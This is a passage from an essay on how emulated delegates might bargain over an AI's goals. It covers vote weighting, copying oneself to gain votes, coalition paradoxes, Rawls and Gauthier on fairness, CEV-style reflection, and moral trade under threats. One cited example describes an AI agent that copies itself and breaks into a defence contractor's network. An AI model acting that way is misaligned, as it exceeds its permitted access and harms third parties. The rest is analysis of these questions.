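- Delegates could have weight in proportion to the number of people they represent. If 60% of the public shared Ben's outlook and the rest shared Ada's, his cause would get 60 units, although he is only one delegate in four.
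- Delegates could have weight in proportion to what they or their supporters contributed. If Ben's supporters had paid for half of the scanning and computing, his cause would get 50.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give some support to rewarding contributions. They think global fairness is compatible with sizeable private returns for developers and investors. However, investors could receive those returns as money, without extra influence over what the AI ultimately pursues. They also note that, if morality rests on a hypothetical contract, as some philosophers hold, AIs able to greatly help or harm us may deserve more weight in that contract. A panel that weighted its delegates this way would reward the power to do harm, even if it kept threats out of the disagreement point.

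Bargaining theory doesn't settle how much a group's size should matter. In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) start from several axioms and derive a family of rules in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to some power α, where α can be any number from zero up. Ada's cause gets 50 units if α is 0, which counts each group once, and 75 if α is 1, which counts each person once. It gets about 63 if α is ½ and 90 if α is 2. All of these rules satisfy the axioms, so the panel would have to choose α on other grounds.

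### Splitting an outlook and adding a person

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that their weighted Nash rule is clone-independent, meaning that its recommendation doesn't change if someone divides her credence in a theory between two identical versions of it. Credences are exponents in the rule, and exponents add when powers of the same gain are multiplied. For example, a gain to the power ½ times the same gain to the power ¼ is that gain to the power ¾.

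Some other rules lack this property. Suppose a person has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another, and always follows the theory she finds most probable. If she splits the first theory into two versions and gives each 30%, she will switch to the second theory, although she has learned nothing that supports it.

Clone independence might seem to stop Ben from gaining weight by copying himself, but it doesn't. It covers the division of a fixed weight, as when Ada's outlook has three quarters of the weight and three delegates hold a quarter each. If every running instance gets a full vote, a new copy of Ben brings new weight with it. The table shows how many units Ben's cause would get against Ada's three delegates:

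| Instances of Ben | Nash rule, one vote per instance | Weighted sum, one vote per instance | Unweighted Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 9 | 75 | 90 | 50 |
| 27 | 90 | 99 | 50 |

The Nash column also shows what Ben's cause would get if each instance received an equal share of the units, and its percentage chance of winning a lottery weighted by votes. If the panel uses such a lottery when talks fail, copies also improve Ben's disagreement point, so he gains from them in two ways. Copying does not change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but only because that solution is also the same whether Ada's cause has one supporter or three.

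An α between 0 and 1 would only slow the process down. With an α of ½, Ben would need 27 instances rather than 9 to get 75 units.

Copying for votes would also favour whoever has the most hardware. Based on the estimate in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, 26 extra instances of Ben would need between 260,000 and about a million H100-class chips. Ada's side could respond by making copies too. If both sides multiplied their numbers by the same factor, the division would return to 75 and 25, after the panel had spent a great deal of money on computing.

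Copies are useful voters only if they want the same outcome as the original. Ben cares about a cause, so any copy of him is an ally. If he mainly wanted a comfortable life for himself, each copy would want one for itself and would be his rival.

Ada's side may already have a similar problem. The example doesn't specify whether the three delegates who share her outlook are different people or three instances of Ada. If they are all instances of Ada and the panel counts people, the split is 50 to 50, and her cause gets a third fewer units than it would under one vote per instance.

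### How three people can lose by uniting

Suppose the three are different people and decide to bargain through one representative. Under the unweighted Nash rule, each bargainer contributes one factor to the product. When the four delegates bargain separately, Ada's utility appears three times and Ben's once, and her cause gets 75 units. If the representative counts as one bargainer, each utility appears once and her cause gets 50, so the three lose 25 units by uniting.

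Harsanyi noticed in 1977 that people can do worse bargaining as a group than alone, which theorists call the Harsanyi paradox or the joint-bargaining paradox. Chae and Heidhues's *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* treats a coalition as one institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. Under their solution, forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where no group can achieve anything without everyone's agreement, but it can in other situations. On this account, a coalition wouldn't benefit Ada's delegates if the AI needs unanimous consent to act, but it could if a majority could operate the AI.

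Chae and Heidhues attribute the loss to people exchanging several "rights to talk" for one when they merge, according to *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005). Vidal-Puga models this as bargaining in which each group agrees on a proposal, chance determines which group's proposal goes forward, and everyone outside that group must accept it. If each group has the same chance, uniting Ada's three delegates reduces their share of the proposals from three quarters to half. In Vidal-Puga's version, a group's chance is proportional to its size, so uniting doesn't reduce the delegates' combined chance.

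He applies both versions to an economy with three members, two of whom can gain nothing from each other without the third. Each of the two can expect a payoff of about 1.135 if they bargain separately. If they merge, this falls to 1.125 when every group has the same chance to propose, but rises to 1.167 when the chances depend on group size, so the paradox disappears. The equivalent remedy in the weighted Nash rule is to let the representative keep all three votes.

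Other theorists accept the paradox. In *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues study a version of the Nash rule in which each person's exponent is one divided by the size of her group. Ada's three delegates would each have an exponent of a third, so together they would count for as much as Ben. They concede that the paradox makes such solutions inadequate in some situations, but think it matters less when people can't leave their groups. Their example is countries negotiating over greenhouse gases, with each country treated as a group of local governments.

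The same formula would solve the problem of copies. Ben's 27 instances can't leave their group, since nothing they do will give them a different original. If each has an exponent of 1/27, together they count as one person, and against Ada's three delegates they get 25 units, as Ben did before he copied himself. The panel needs to treat the 27 copies as one bargainer, but treating three friends who unite that way is unfair. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so the panel has to decide which bargainers are separate people before it applies any rule.

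How a bloc approves deals may also matter. *Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo) models two groups that divide a fixed surplus, each of which needs a certain majority of its members to ratify the result. A group's total share increases with the majority required but doesn't depend on the group's size. If this applies to Ada's three delegates, their bloc would get more if each could veto a deal than if any two could approve it. Ben could do the same by giving each of his copies a veto.

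### Who votes when a person has many copies

*Ideas wanted*, a forum post, asked how much of democracy could survive in a world where software can copy people again and again. One commenter replied that one vote per instance would severely restrict the creation of legal copies, because anyone rich enough to run copies would want them. The alternative he saw was a huge majority of copies without a vote. Bostrom and Shulman similarly write that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

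A third possibility is one vote per original human. An emulated person inherits the vote she had before scanning and shares it with any copies. If the original human survives scanning, she shares the vote with her emulation. The main advantage is that copying never creates a vote.

Its supporters also foresee that people could get around it by using software to generate a new human-like mind that is nobody's copy but is designed to vote a certain way. They would give votes to new minds only if making them was no faster, cheaper or more predictable than raising a child to adulthood. Parents can try to raise a loyal supporter of their party, but it takes about 18 years and often fails.

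People who share a vote need a rule for using it. Suppose 14 of Ben's 27 instances come to prefer Ada's cause. If each instance controls 1/27 of his vote, Ben's cause gets about 12 units. If the majority casts the whole vote, his cause gets nothing. If only 13 instances had changed their minds, his cause would have got about 13 units under the first rule and 25 under the second. Dividing the vote avoids this jump and gives the other delegates less reason to pressure the one instance whose change of mind would change the result.

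Some supporters of this rule would divide a person's moral worth as well as her vote, which is much harder to defend. Suppose the AI could spare either all 27 instances of Ben or two of Ada's delegates the same pain. If the 27 instances together had only one person's moral worth, the AI should spare Ada's two delegates. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, which suggests that the pain of all 27 should count. They also think that beings with the same moral status need not have the same legal rights. For example, copies that someone had mass-produced illegally might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin, to remove the incentive to make them. A panel could likewise limit the copies' votes while giving full weight to their suffering.

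The panel could instead count goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, consider a similar problem, which is how to decide which AI is liable for harm. In their opening example, an AI agent makes 17 copies of itself to speed up somebody's internet connection, and one or more of them breaks into a defence contractor's network. They ask whether the original and its copies are one agent or 18, and conclude that the law needs to identify lasting units with coherent goals, because a penalty deters only an agent whose goals it frustrates. By this standard, all of Ben's instances would count as one. But so would Ada's three delegates, even if they were different people who had never met, because they want the same thing. Counting goals works for deterrence, but on the panel it would take votes away from people for agreeing with one another.

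Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company run by AIs, and expect the AIs to share control of its money and computing power only with others that have the same goals. A fixed vote or share of resources would give Ben a similar reason for caution. Every copy he made could spend part of his 25 units, so he would copy himself only if he needed the help and trusted the copy.

Giving delegates less weight the more they resemble the others is a less drastic version of counting goals. If two delegates were almost identical, the second would add little weight. But people could get around this by changing traits that don't matter to them. Ben could give each copy a different favourite colour, taste in music and accent without changing its devotion to his cause. The panel would have to know which differences matter, and Ada's delegates would still lose weight for resembling one another.

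On a panel that makes only one decision, limits on copying would probably be enough. The operators control the hardware, so they could fix the number of seats before scanning anyone and have every later copy share its original's seat. Enforcing these limits in a whole society of emulated people would require monitoring every computer capable of running a mind, including private ones. Bostrom and Shulman think such monitoring will be necessary anyway to protect digital minds from abuse.

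### When a copy becomes somebody else

Sharing a vote seems reasonable for two instances of a person that separated this morning, but much less so if they separated thirty years ago and now have different friends, jobs and politics. Nobody proposes that identical twins share a vote, even though they began as one embryo.

Researchers count AI minds by different criteria for different purposes. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), on protecting AI systems that may be conscious, treats each running instance as a separate subject, although instances that share information might form a larger whole. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses work that emphasises coherent desires or values when identifying beings with moral claims, and notes that responsibility is another reason to distinguish one mind from another. An instance of Ben could therefore count as a separate subject when the aim is to prevent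 pain, but not yet as a separate voter.

How long a copy has lived is probably the simplest test of whether it should get a vote. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe that Rawls attributed his two capacities to people over a complete life, so a language model that runs for several minutes might be able to feel but is less clearly a person. On this view, a copy started an hour before the vote has a much weaker claim to its own seat than one that has lived independently for decades. But an emulated copy inherits its original's memories, so it may remember a life it didn't live.

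The panel would have to measure the time by the calendar. If it counted the years a copy had experienced, anyone who could afford to run copies quickly could produce adults at short notice. Even with calendar time, Ben could make 26 copies two decades before a vote he expected to matter.

A test based on values would be harder to exploit in this way, because a copy whose values had changed would no longer reliably support Ben's cause. But the copies would know what the test was for, so they could pretend to disagree with Ben or disagree sincerely about something trivial. The test would also be unfair to a copy who had lived apart from Ben for fifty years and still agreed with him, as many siblings agree about politics.

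Whatever the threshold, it's hard to justify giving someone 1/27 of a vote because of a decision her original made before she existed. One remedy would be to require the original to set aside part of her own vote permanently for each copy. She would then share the burden of her decision, but the copies would still start with less than anyone else. Another would be to give copies a full vote once they had lived separately for long enough, and limit how many copies anyone may make. That would be fairer to the copies, but the limits would have to hold for decades.

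### Who has a seat at all

The proposal to build everyone a private utopia limits the bargain to people alive when the AI starts. Its defender argues for this limit on the grounds that the AI can reliably identify only people who exist, and that its builders need acceptance of the launch only from them. Future people would still matter to the extent that existing people cared about them.

A critic objects that future people may need their own say. Suppose 90% of existing people want to admit new people to the bargaining as they are born, but the other 10% will agree only if they keep their share of power forever. If each new generation contains the same proportion of holdouts, the power open to newcomers shrinks by a tenth with each one. After 20 generations, about 12% would be left.

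The defender replies that the bargain happens only once, so the first 10% keep their 10% and no more, which he considers acceptable in exchange for their support. The critic partly accepts this, since people who wanted a better arrangement for newcomers could agree on it in the first round. But they would have to offer the holdouts something in return, and the future people would have no bargaining power to contribute.

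Bostrom and Shulman would benefit a much wider group, including nonhuman animals and past generations. They think past generations should plausibly receive at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation. The dead can't vote, but others could carry out their wishes. Bostrom and Shulman also think every living person should have access to at least a fantastically good life. They find the case weaker for guaranteeing each person a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, and weaker still for guaranteeing existing humanity as a whole about 10%. A quadrillionth each for eight billion people would total about eight millionths of those resources.

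Some people may be satisfied with a tiny share. In another example from Bostrom and Shulman, humans get 0.01% of all resources and digital minds that benefit far more from resources get the rest. They suggest that this could be over 90% as good, by ordinary human standards, as humans getting everything. A delegate with such preferences could accept a smaller weight and lose little, while one for whom the hundredth unit of resources does as much good as the first would lose in proportion to any cut in weight.

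None of this helps people whose outlook has no delegate. Whoever chooses which brains to scan can largely determine the result, even if every later step is fair. An operator who wanted Ada's cause to win could scan three people who already supported it, without rigging a vote or making a threat. Volunteers may be unrepresentative too. If scanning destroys the brain, most of the first volunteers might be people close to death or people who regard emulation as a form of survival.

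Choosing delegates by lot would remove deliberate bias, but a panel of four is too small to be representative. If the public were evenly divided between the two outlooks, only 37.5% of randomly chosen panels would have two delegates from each side. Half would be split three to one, and one in eight would be unanimous. Under one vote per person, the same public could give Ben's cause anything from 0 to 100 units.

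Weighting delegates by the number of people they represent would correct a three-to-one panel, if someone had surveyed the public. It would not help an outlook that had no delegate. An outlook held by 5% of the public would be absent from about 81% of four-person panels chosen by lot. The operators could reserve a seat for it, but they would first have to decide which of the public's many outlooks deserved one.

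## Whether a bargained outcome is worth pursuing

Suppose that nobody lied, made threats or rigged the choice of delegates, and that Ada's side and Ben agreed to give 75 of the 100 units to her cause and 25 to his. Whether an AI should then pursue that division depends on what makes an outcome good, and there are at least four candidates:

- It could be morally right, whatever the delegates think.
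- It could do the most for the welfare of everybody it affects.
- It could be fair to the delegates.
- It could be something the parties can accept and won't try to overturn.

A deal can meet one of these standards and fail another. If Ben's cause is worthless, giving it 25 units is a moral mistake, but the deal may still be fair to Ben and keep the peace.

### Judging and bargaining

The best-known reason to expect groups to find the truth is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With 101 such judges, that probability rises to about 0.98.

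Condorcet's jury theorem requires judges who are better than chance. If each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability only 0.352. The theorem also requires errors that are at least partly independent. If a judge is right with probability 0.6, three identical copies of that judge always give the same answer, so their majority is also right with probability 0.6. If there is a 10% chance that a flaw in the emulation method leads every delegate to the same wrong answer, a panel of any size can be right at most 90% of the time.

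Unlike judges, who vote for what they believe, bargainers press for what they want. Suppose one of the two causes is better, each was equally likely beforehand to be that one, and each delegate is an independent judge who is right with probability 0.6. A vote of three to one for Ada's cause then makes it 69% likely to be the better one. A vote of thirty to ten would make it 99.97% likely, because the strength of the evidence depends on the size of the lead. But with one vote per person and a disagreement point of zero, the Nash rule gives Ada's cause 75 units in both cases.

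In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill similarly argue that a process designed to give everyone what they want can produce very different results from one that best combines their guesses about what is right. They also distinguish two motives for doing good. Someone might want to help the poor and still want to if she learned that something else was better, or she might want to do whatever is best and currently believe that this means helping the poor.

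If all four delegates want to do whatever is best but disagree about what that is, each should treat the others' opinions as evidence. If they just want their own causes to do well, counting delegates shows little more than which cause is more popular.

### Why delegates may avoid evidence

Critics of moral parliaments have objected that the delegates have no reason to find out which theory is right. Suppose a person's parliament has 60 utilitarians and 40 egoists, and a year of studying ethics is equally likely to raise the utilitarians to 90 seats or cut them to 30. On average they would still have 60. The same is true of evidence in general, since anyone who expects new evidence to raise her credence in a theory on average should have raised it already. Neither bloc expects to gain seats, so neither would give up anything for the study.

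But the study would be valuable to the person herself. If she follows whichever theory she finds more probable, she has a 60% chance of following the right one now. After the study, her chance would be either 90% or 70%, an average of 80%.

The delegates might even give up resources to prevent the study. If they divide 100 units in proportion to seats and have square-root utilities, the study would lower the utilitarians' expected utility from 7.7 to 7.5 and the egoists' from 6.3 to 5.8.

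One suggested remedy is for each delegate to predict the results on the assumption that her own theory is true. The utilitarians would then expect an average of 75 seats after the study, and the egoists would expect 62.5 for themselves, so both would vote for the study. Each group would expect the findings to favour it, but neither could ignore or reinterpret an unwelcome result after it arrived. Lloyd's imaginary agents, each certain of its own theory, would already reason this way.

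An emulated person with a fixed vote keeps it even when the evidence goes against her outlook, but she and the other delegates can change their minds. If she wants to do whatever is best, she has the usual reason to seek evidence. If she cares only about her present cause, seeking evidence is a risk, because it could lower that cause's share as well as raise it.

Suppose a long discussion would lead all four delegates to the same outlook. Ben's cause would otherwise get 25 units, so he would agree to the discussion only if he thought he had more than a 50% chance of winning everyone over. Ada's side would otherwise get 75 units, so it would want a chance of at least 87%. If both sides estimate the chances in the same way, at least one will refuse. Both will agree only if each is confident of winning.

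The objection therefore applies to people who are attached to particular causes. Operators could reduce the problem by requiring the delegates to examine the evidence before bargaining, and by paying for the research from outside the 100 units. If the delegates had to pay from their own shares, each might wait for the others to pay, as with other public goods.

### Welfare

Bargaining rules depend on how much the delegates value each outcome, which may have little to do with how well anybody's life goes. Suppose Ada's cause is a monument that nobody will ever visit, and every unit could instead relieve suffering outside the panel, which none of the delegates cares about. Moving a unit from the monument to the sufferers would lower the utility of Ada's side without raising any other delegate's, so no efficient bargain would do it. A weighted sum has the same fault because it uses the same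 utilities.

Forethought considers whether people who pursue only their own good could still bring about a nearly ideal future, much as traders have made the world richer without trying to. It thinks this would require strong assumptions, for example that people can have the best experiences and recognise them when they do. Otherwise they might improve their own lives but create too few other good lives, or create digital servants with bad lives.

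Delegates who all care about welfare may still disagree about what it is. One may think a good life is a pleasant one, and another that it is one that satisfies the preferences of the person living it. Today both would favour curing diseases. But if an AI could shape lives very precisely, the first might want something like uninterrupted bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, which the second could regard as nearly worthless. So their agreement about present priorities doesn't show that they would agree about how to use vast resources.

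### Fairness and the starting point

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that bargaining could provide a foundation for morality. Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, started from Rawls's remark that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice. In his later book *Morals by Agreement*, he argued roughly that morality consists of the terms that rational people would agree to for their mutual advantage, and that they have reason to keep those terms even when they could gain by cheating.

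This is attractive for a panel because Ada and Ben can see that a deal would benefit them both even if they share no moral beliefs. *Rationality in Agreement* (2009), a commentary on Gauthier's book, contrasts his theory with Rawls's, in which people choose principles of justice from an initial position of fair equality. The commentator holds a third view, that the moral principles that apply to a person come from conventions that person has actually accepted, if only implicitly, in dealing with others.

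Rawls objected that bargaining alone could distribute benefits "to each according to his threat advantage", which he did not consider a conception of justice. For example, Ben raised his share from 30 units to 50 by threatening sabotage.

A defender of Gauthier can reply that many institutions people accept reflect bargaining power. A union, for example, gets better wages because it can strike. If morality has to benefit everyone who takes part, it may have to offer powerful people enough to keep them from walking away. A follower of Rawls can answer that this explains why people accept certain terms, but not why the terms are just.

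Gauthier did not want to reward threats. In his theory, people may not improve their bargaining position by making others worse off than they would have been without any interaction. This would rule out Ben's sabotage and return the split to 70 and 30. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for such theories. If a theory needs a moral rule to make the starting point fair, it is unclear what the agreement contributes, but without such a rule the agreement may reward threats.

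Gauthier answers that the rule is itself rational, because people have no good reason to keep a coerced agreement once the coercion ends. This is less convincing for a panel that sets an AI's aims permanently, because the AI would carry out the deal whether or not Ben still saw any reason to keep it.

Even the 70 to 30 split is only as fair as the fallbacks behind it, which the operators may have chosen. Rawls's solution was to imagine people choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would turn out to be. This removes threats, but people can still disagree about what someone behind the veil would choose. In the original example with four delegates, Harsanyi's chooser would maximise average utility and give 90 units to Ada's cause and 10 to Ben's, if their scales were comparable. Someone who wanted to protect whoever ended up worst off, as Rawls recommended,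 would give each cause 50.

A panel could use a limited version of the veil by agreeing on its bargaining rule before anyone knew how many delegates shared each outlook. Ada and Ben would know their own values but not which of them would be in the majority.

Mutual advantage also gives no protection to those who have nothing to offer, such as animals and people who don't yet exist. Even some sympathetic readers of Gauthier think his theory fails to capture ordinary concern for others. If Ben's cause is protecting animals, the animals' interests count only because Ben has a seat.

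### What the parties can accept

Delegates who can't agree about what is right or fair may still find a deal they all accept. The simplest argument for a deal is that it avoids a fight. Suppose that if talks failed, a struggle over the AI would destroy 40 of the 100 units, and Ada's side would have a three in four chance of winning the rest. The struggle would have an expected utility of about 5.8 for Ada's side and 1.9 for Ben, so both would prefer any split that gave Ada's cause between 34 and 96 units. Avoiding the struggle is therefore a strong reason to make a deal, but it hardly helps the delegates choose between an even split and one that leaves Ben with 4 units.

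Legitimacy may narrow the range. People are more willing to live with a decision if they, or somebody who shared their views, took part in making it. Ben might accept 4 units to avoid a fight but see the result as a surrender, and his supporters might try to overturn it later. The participants mostly chose the compromise with the larger product, which suggests that outsiders might find a Nash bargain reasonable, although they were not losing anything themselves.

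Sharing power also gives some protection against one person's errors. Suppose each delegate has an independent 10% chance of having values so mistaken that whatever she controls becomes worthless. If one person controls all 100 units, there is a 10% chance of losing everything. If four people control 25 units each, the average loss is still 10 units, but the chance of losing everything falls to 0.01%.

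This works only if the delegates can't ruin one another's shares. If a single mistaken delegate could destroy everything, the chance of disaster would rise from 10% to about 34%. Requiring all four to approve any dangerous action would lower it to 0.01%, but would also let any delegate block a good one.

The main objection to relying on acceptance is that a deal may affect people who never accepted it. Four delegates could reach a deal by taking resources from people outside the panel, who have no chance to refuse. The delegates' agreement would give those outsiders no reason to accept the result.

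Giving everyone a seat would not be enough to protect minorities either. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* considers a parliament in which each individual has a delegate who represents her interests perfectly. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.) Without the lottery that gives minorities their bargaining power, any majority that voted together, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

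A majority could also unintentionally harm a minority by banning something the majority doesn't care about. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the analogy of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have criminalised. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might regard this as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

### Reflection before bargaining

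Ada and Ben might hold their present values partly because of ignorance or muddled thinking, and a bargain would preserve those mistakes. An alternative is to let people reflect first. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an AI based on CEV would act on what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control, but only to the extent that most of them would want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. If Ada and Ben still disagreed after reflection, the panel would need another rule for the part of the future they disagreed about.

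*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) makes precise the idea of having an AI pursue whatever a person would conclude given enough time to think. It defines the AI's goal as the values an emulated person would eventually settle on in a hypothetical environment with practically unlimited computing power. The AI only has to reason about what the answer would probably be, much as people can reason about calculations too long to carry out, so it doesn't have to run this enormous computation.

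Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

In the discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one reader worried that a person shut in a box for life to answer a moral question would become bored or mentally ill, and might give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that, with so much computing power, she would probably begin by making herself a very pleasant environment. She could also create a community to work with by emulating herself or other people.

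Critics answered that a small difference in her early choices could affect all her later ones and completely change the result. She might create an attractive companion and never get to the moral question. She would also have to keep her values from drifting while organising an entire society, which one critic thought far too hard for one person. Christiano himself noted that once she realised she was in a hypothetical situation, she might change her mind about whether hypothetical people matter.

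The AI also has to act before it has worked out her conclusions. It might realise early on, as any of us could, that she would disapprove of torture, and avoid it. But if the definition were too hard to reason about, the AI might destroy much of what she valued while acquiring the computing power to find out what that was.

Christiano's proposal starts with one person, who would have complete power over everybody she later emulated. It could start with a panel of four people instead, but before they began to reflect, they would have to use the values they had at the time to agree on rules for sharing the computing power, inviting newcomers and deciding when to stop.

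Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, applied the idea of a parliament to reflection by a single person. They began with theories on which something is good for you if an ideal version of you, fully informed and perfectly rational, would advise you to want it. If you reach for a glass of bleach because you think it is water, the ideal version would tell you not to drink it. The philosopher David Sobel had raised four objections to such theories:

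- Ideal versions of you at different times may give conflicting advice.
- Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may bias you about the next. The ideal version would therefore have to forget each life before starting another, then remember them all at once. By then it might see them too differently to judge them properly.
- Recovering all those memories might drive the ideal version mad.
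- The ideal version might find your life so limited, compared with its own, that it would think you better off dead.

Muehlhauser and Williamson propose simulating many versions of the person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions then vote and trade with one another in a parliament. This offers a way to combine conflicting advice, and it avoids the objections about memory because no version has to live through several lives and forget them.

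Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the last objection still applies. Also, no member of the parliament has lived all the lives that need comparing. If most possible paths would drive the person mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad. The simulated versions might also have moral claims of their own. But Muehlhauser and Williamson think some inaccuracy may be tolerable, because their method is meant to help an AI find out what a person values, not to define those values.

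Such a parliament could decide how to use Ben's vote on a panel, just as several copies of him might. Members who came to prefer Ada's cause might have better judgment than Ben, but he might not recognise them as speaking for him.

Forethought suspects that many people would react this way to their idealised selves. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner might suspect that, after countless years of moral reflection, they could not justify putting that partner's interests first, but most people would probably buy the present anyway. Explaining the arguments might not help much if following them took far more time or intelligence than the person had. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

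Reflection may therefore bring a panel closer to the moral truth while making its decision less acceptable to the people it is supposed to represent. Ben could keep the right to reject what his idealised versions decided, but that would lose the benefit of their reflection in the cases where they disagreed with him most.

### If the delegates come to agree

If Ben came to share Ada's outlook completely, every efficient rule would give her cause all 100 units, whatever the weights and disagreement points. But two people with the same moral theory could still compete for resources, because people usually care more about whether they themselves starve than about whether a stranger does.

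Moral agreement might also have to be extremely precise. Forethought gives the example of two people who both become classical utilitarians. They would still need to agree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. If an AI filled the universe with exactly what one of them wanted, the other might think most of the universe's value had been lost.

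People with similar views can even gain less from trading with each other. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is important, but they worship different gods, and no activity can serve both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie's values are closer to Bob's, but she probably has more to gain by trading with Claudia.

If delegates did converge, the reason would matter. People may come to agree because disagreeing has bad consequences for them. The Mormon Church renounced polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Emulated delegates might likewise adopt the operators' views because the operators control the computers the delegates run on. They might also converge because the same persuasive AI adviser influenced them all.

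Present agreement is weak evidence of what people would conclude after much more thought. Forethought compares it to people who have each walked 10 metres from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together, but they will be far apart if they keep walking for 100 miles.

Operators could get better evidence by having Ada and Ben reflect separately, with different advisers and the arguments in different orders. If they still reached the same conclusion, pressure and persuasion would be less likely explanations. But the conclusion might reflect something peculiar to human psychology. It would be stronger evidence of moral truth if aliens and AIs with very different starting points reached it too.

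Forethought considers widespread convergence on the right values unlikely, although some early readers of its essay thought that even a global dictator would eventually work out what was best and pursue it. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people who learn them won't want to act on them. People who suspect this might even prefer not to learn them. If there are no such truths, different people have no particular reason to arrive at the same values. They may disagree about how far to trust their intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far they are willing to move from their current values.

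### Compromise without convergence

Forethought is more hopeful about a future in which only some people converge on the right values and then trade with everyone else. In one of its examples, most people want a comfortable, recognisably human utopia, while a smaller group wants to maximise total happiness. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other accessible galaxies, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted. People with different values could also sometimes use the same resources. If one group cared only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members were both blissful and wise.

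*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes another disagreement in which trade might help. Some people want the future to remain recognisably human, while others hope for successors with radically different values, but both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe.

Advanced AI could make moral trade easier by searching for deals people had missed and making contracts much harder to break. But groups that value every additional galaxy as much as the last would still gain little from trade. If such groups dominate, the value of the future depends largely on how many resources people with the right values already control. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists are about ten times as common among people with such unlimited wants as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of this group.

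The timing of a bargain also matters. Suppose somebody urgently wants a comfortable life and also wants more galaxies, less strongly but without the desire diminishing as she gets more. In a Nash bargain held today, a comfortable life might give her most of what she wants, and other people could use most of the galaxies. If she bargained after becoming very rich, she would already have the comfortable life, so only more galaxies would satisfy her. A panel might therefore reach a better compromise by settling large questions early, but its delegates would then have less time to reflect.

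Threats could undo the benefits of trade. If Ben cares about animals and Ada doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. He might pay, or she might carry out the threat, and he would probably regard either result as worse than a world without her. Forethought considers what would happen if people spent a small but meaningful fraction of all resources on carrying out threats. The answer depends on which moral view is correct:

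| Correct moral view | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, and bad things don't weigh much more than good things | A mostly great future |
| Bad things weigh much more than good things | A mostly great future is unlikely |
| The totals of good and bad things have separate, equal limits | The future reaches both limits and is worth no more than zero |
| Value has no upper limit, and bad things don't weigh much more than good things | Uncertain, because trade helps less |

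Extortion could do great damage even if nobody carried out a threat. People with the right values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples. Forethought hasn't studied threats in depth, and doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last.

It still recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up a lot, and giving a small share of resources to outlooks that are easy to satisfy. On a panel, blocking Ada's threat to the animals could matter more than whether Ben's cause received 10 units or 25.
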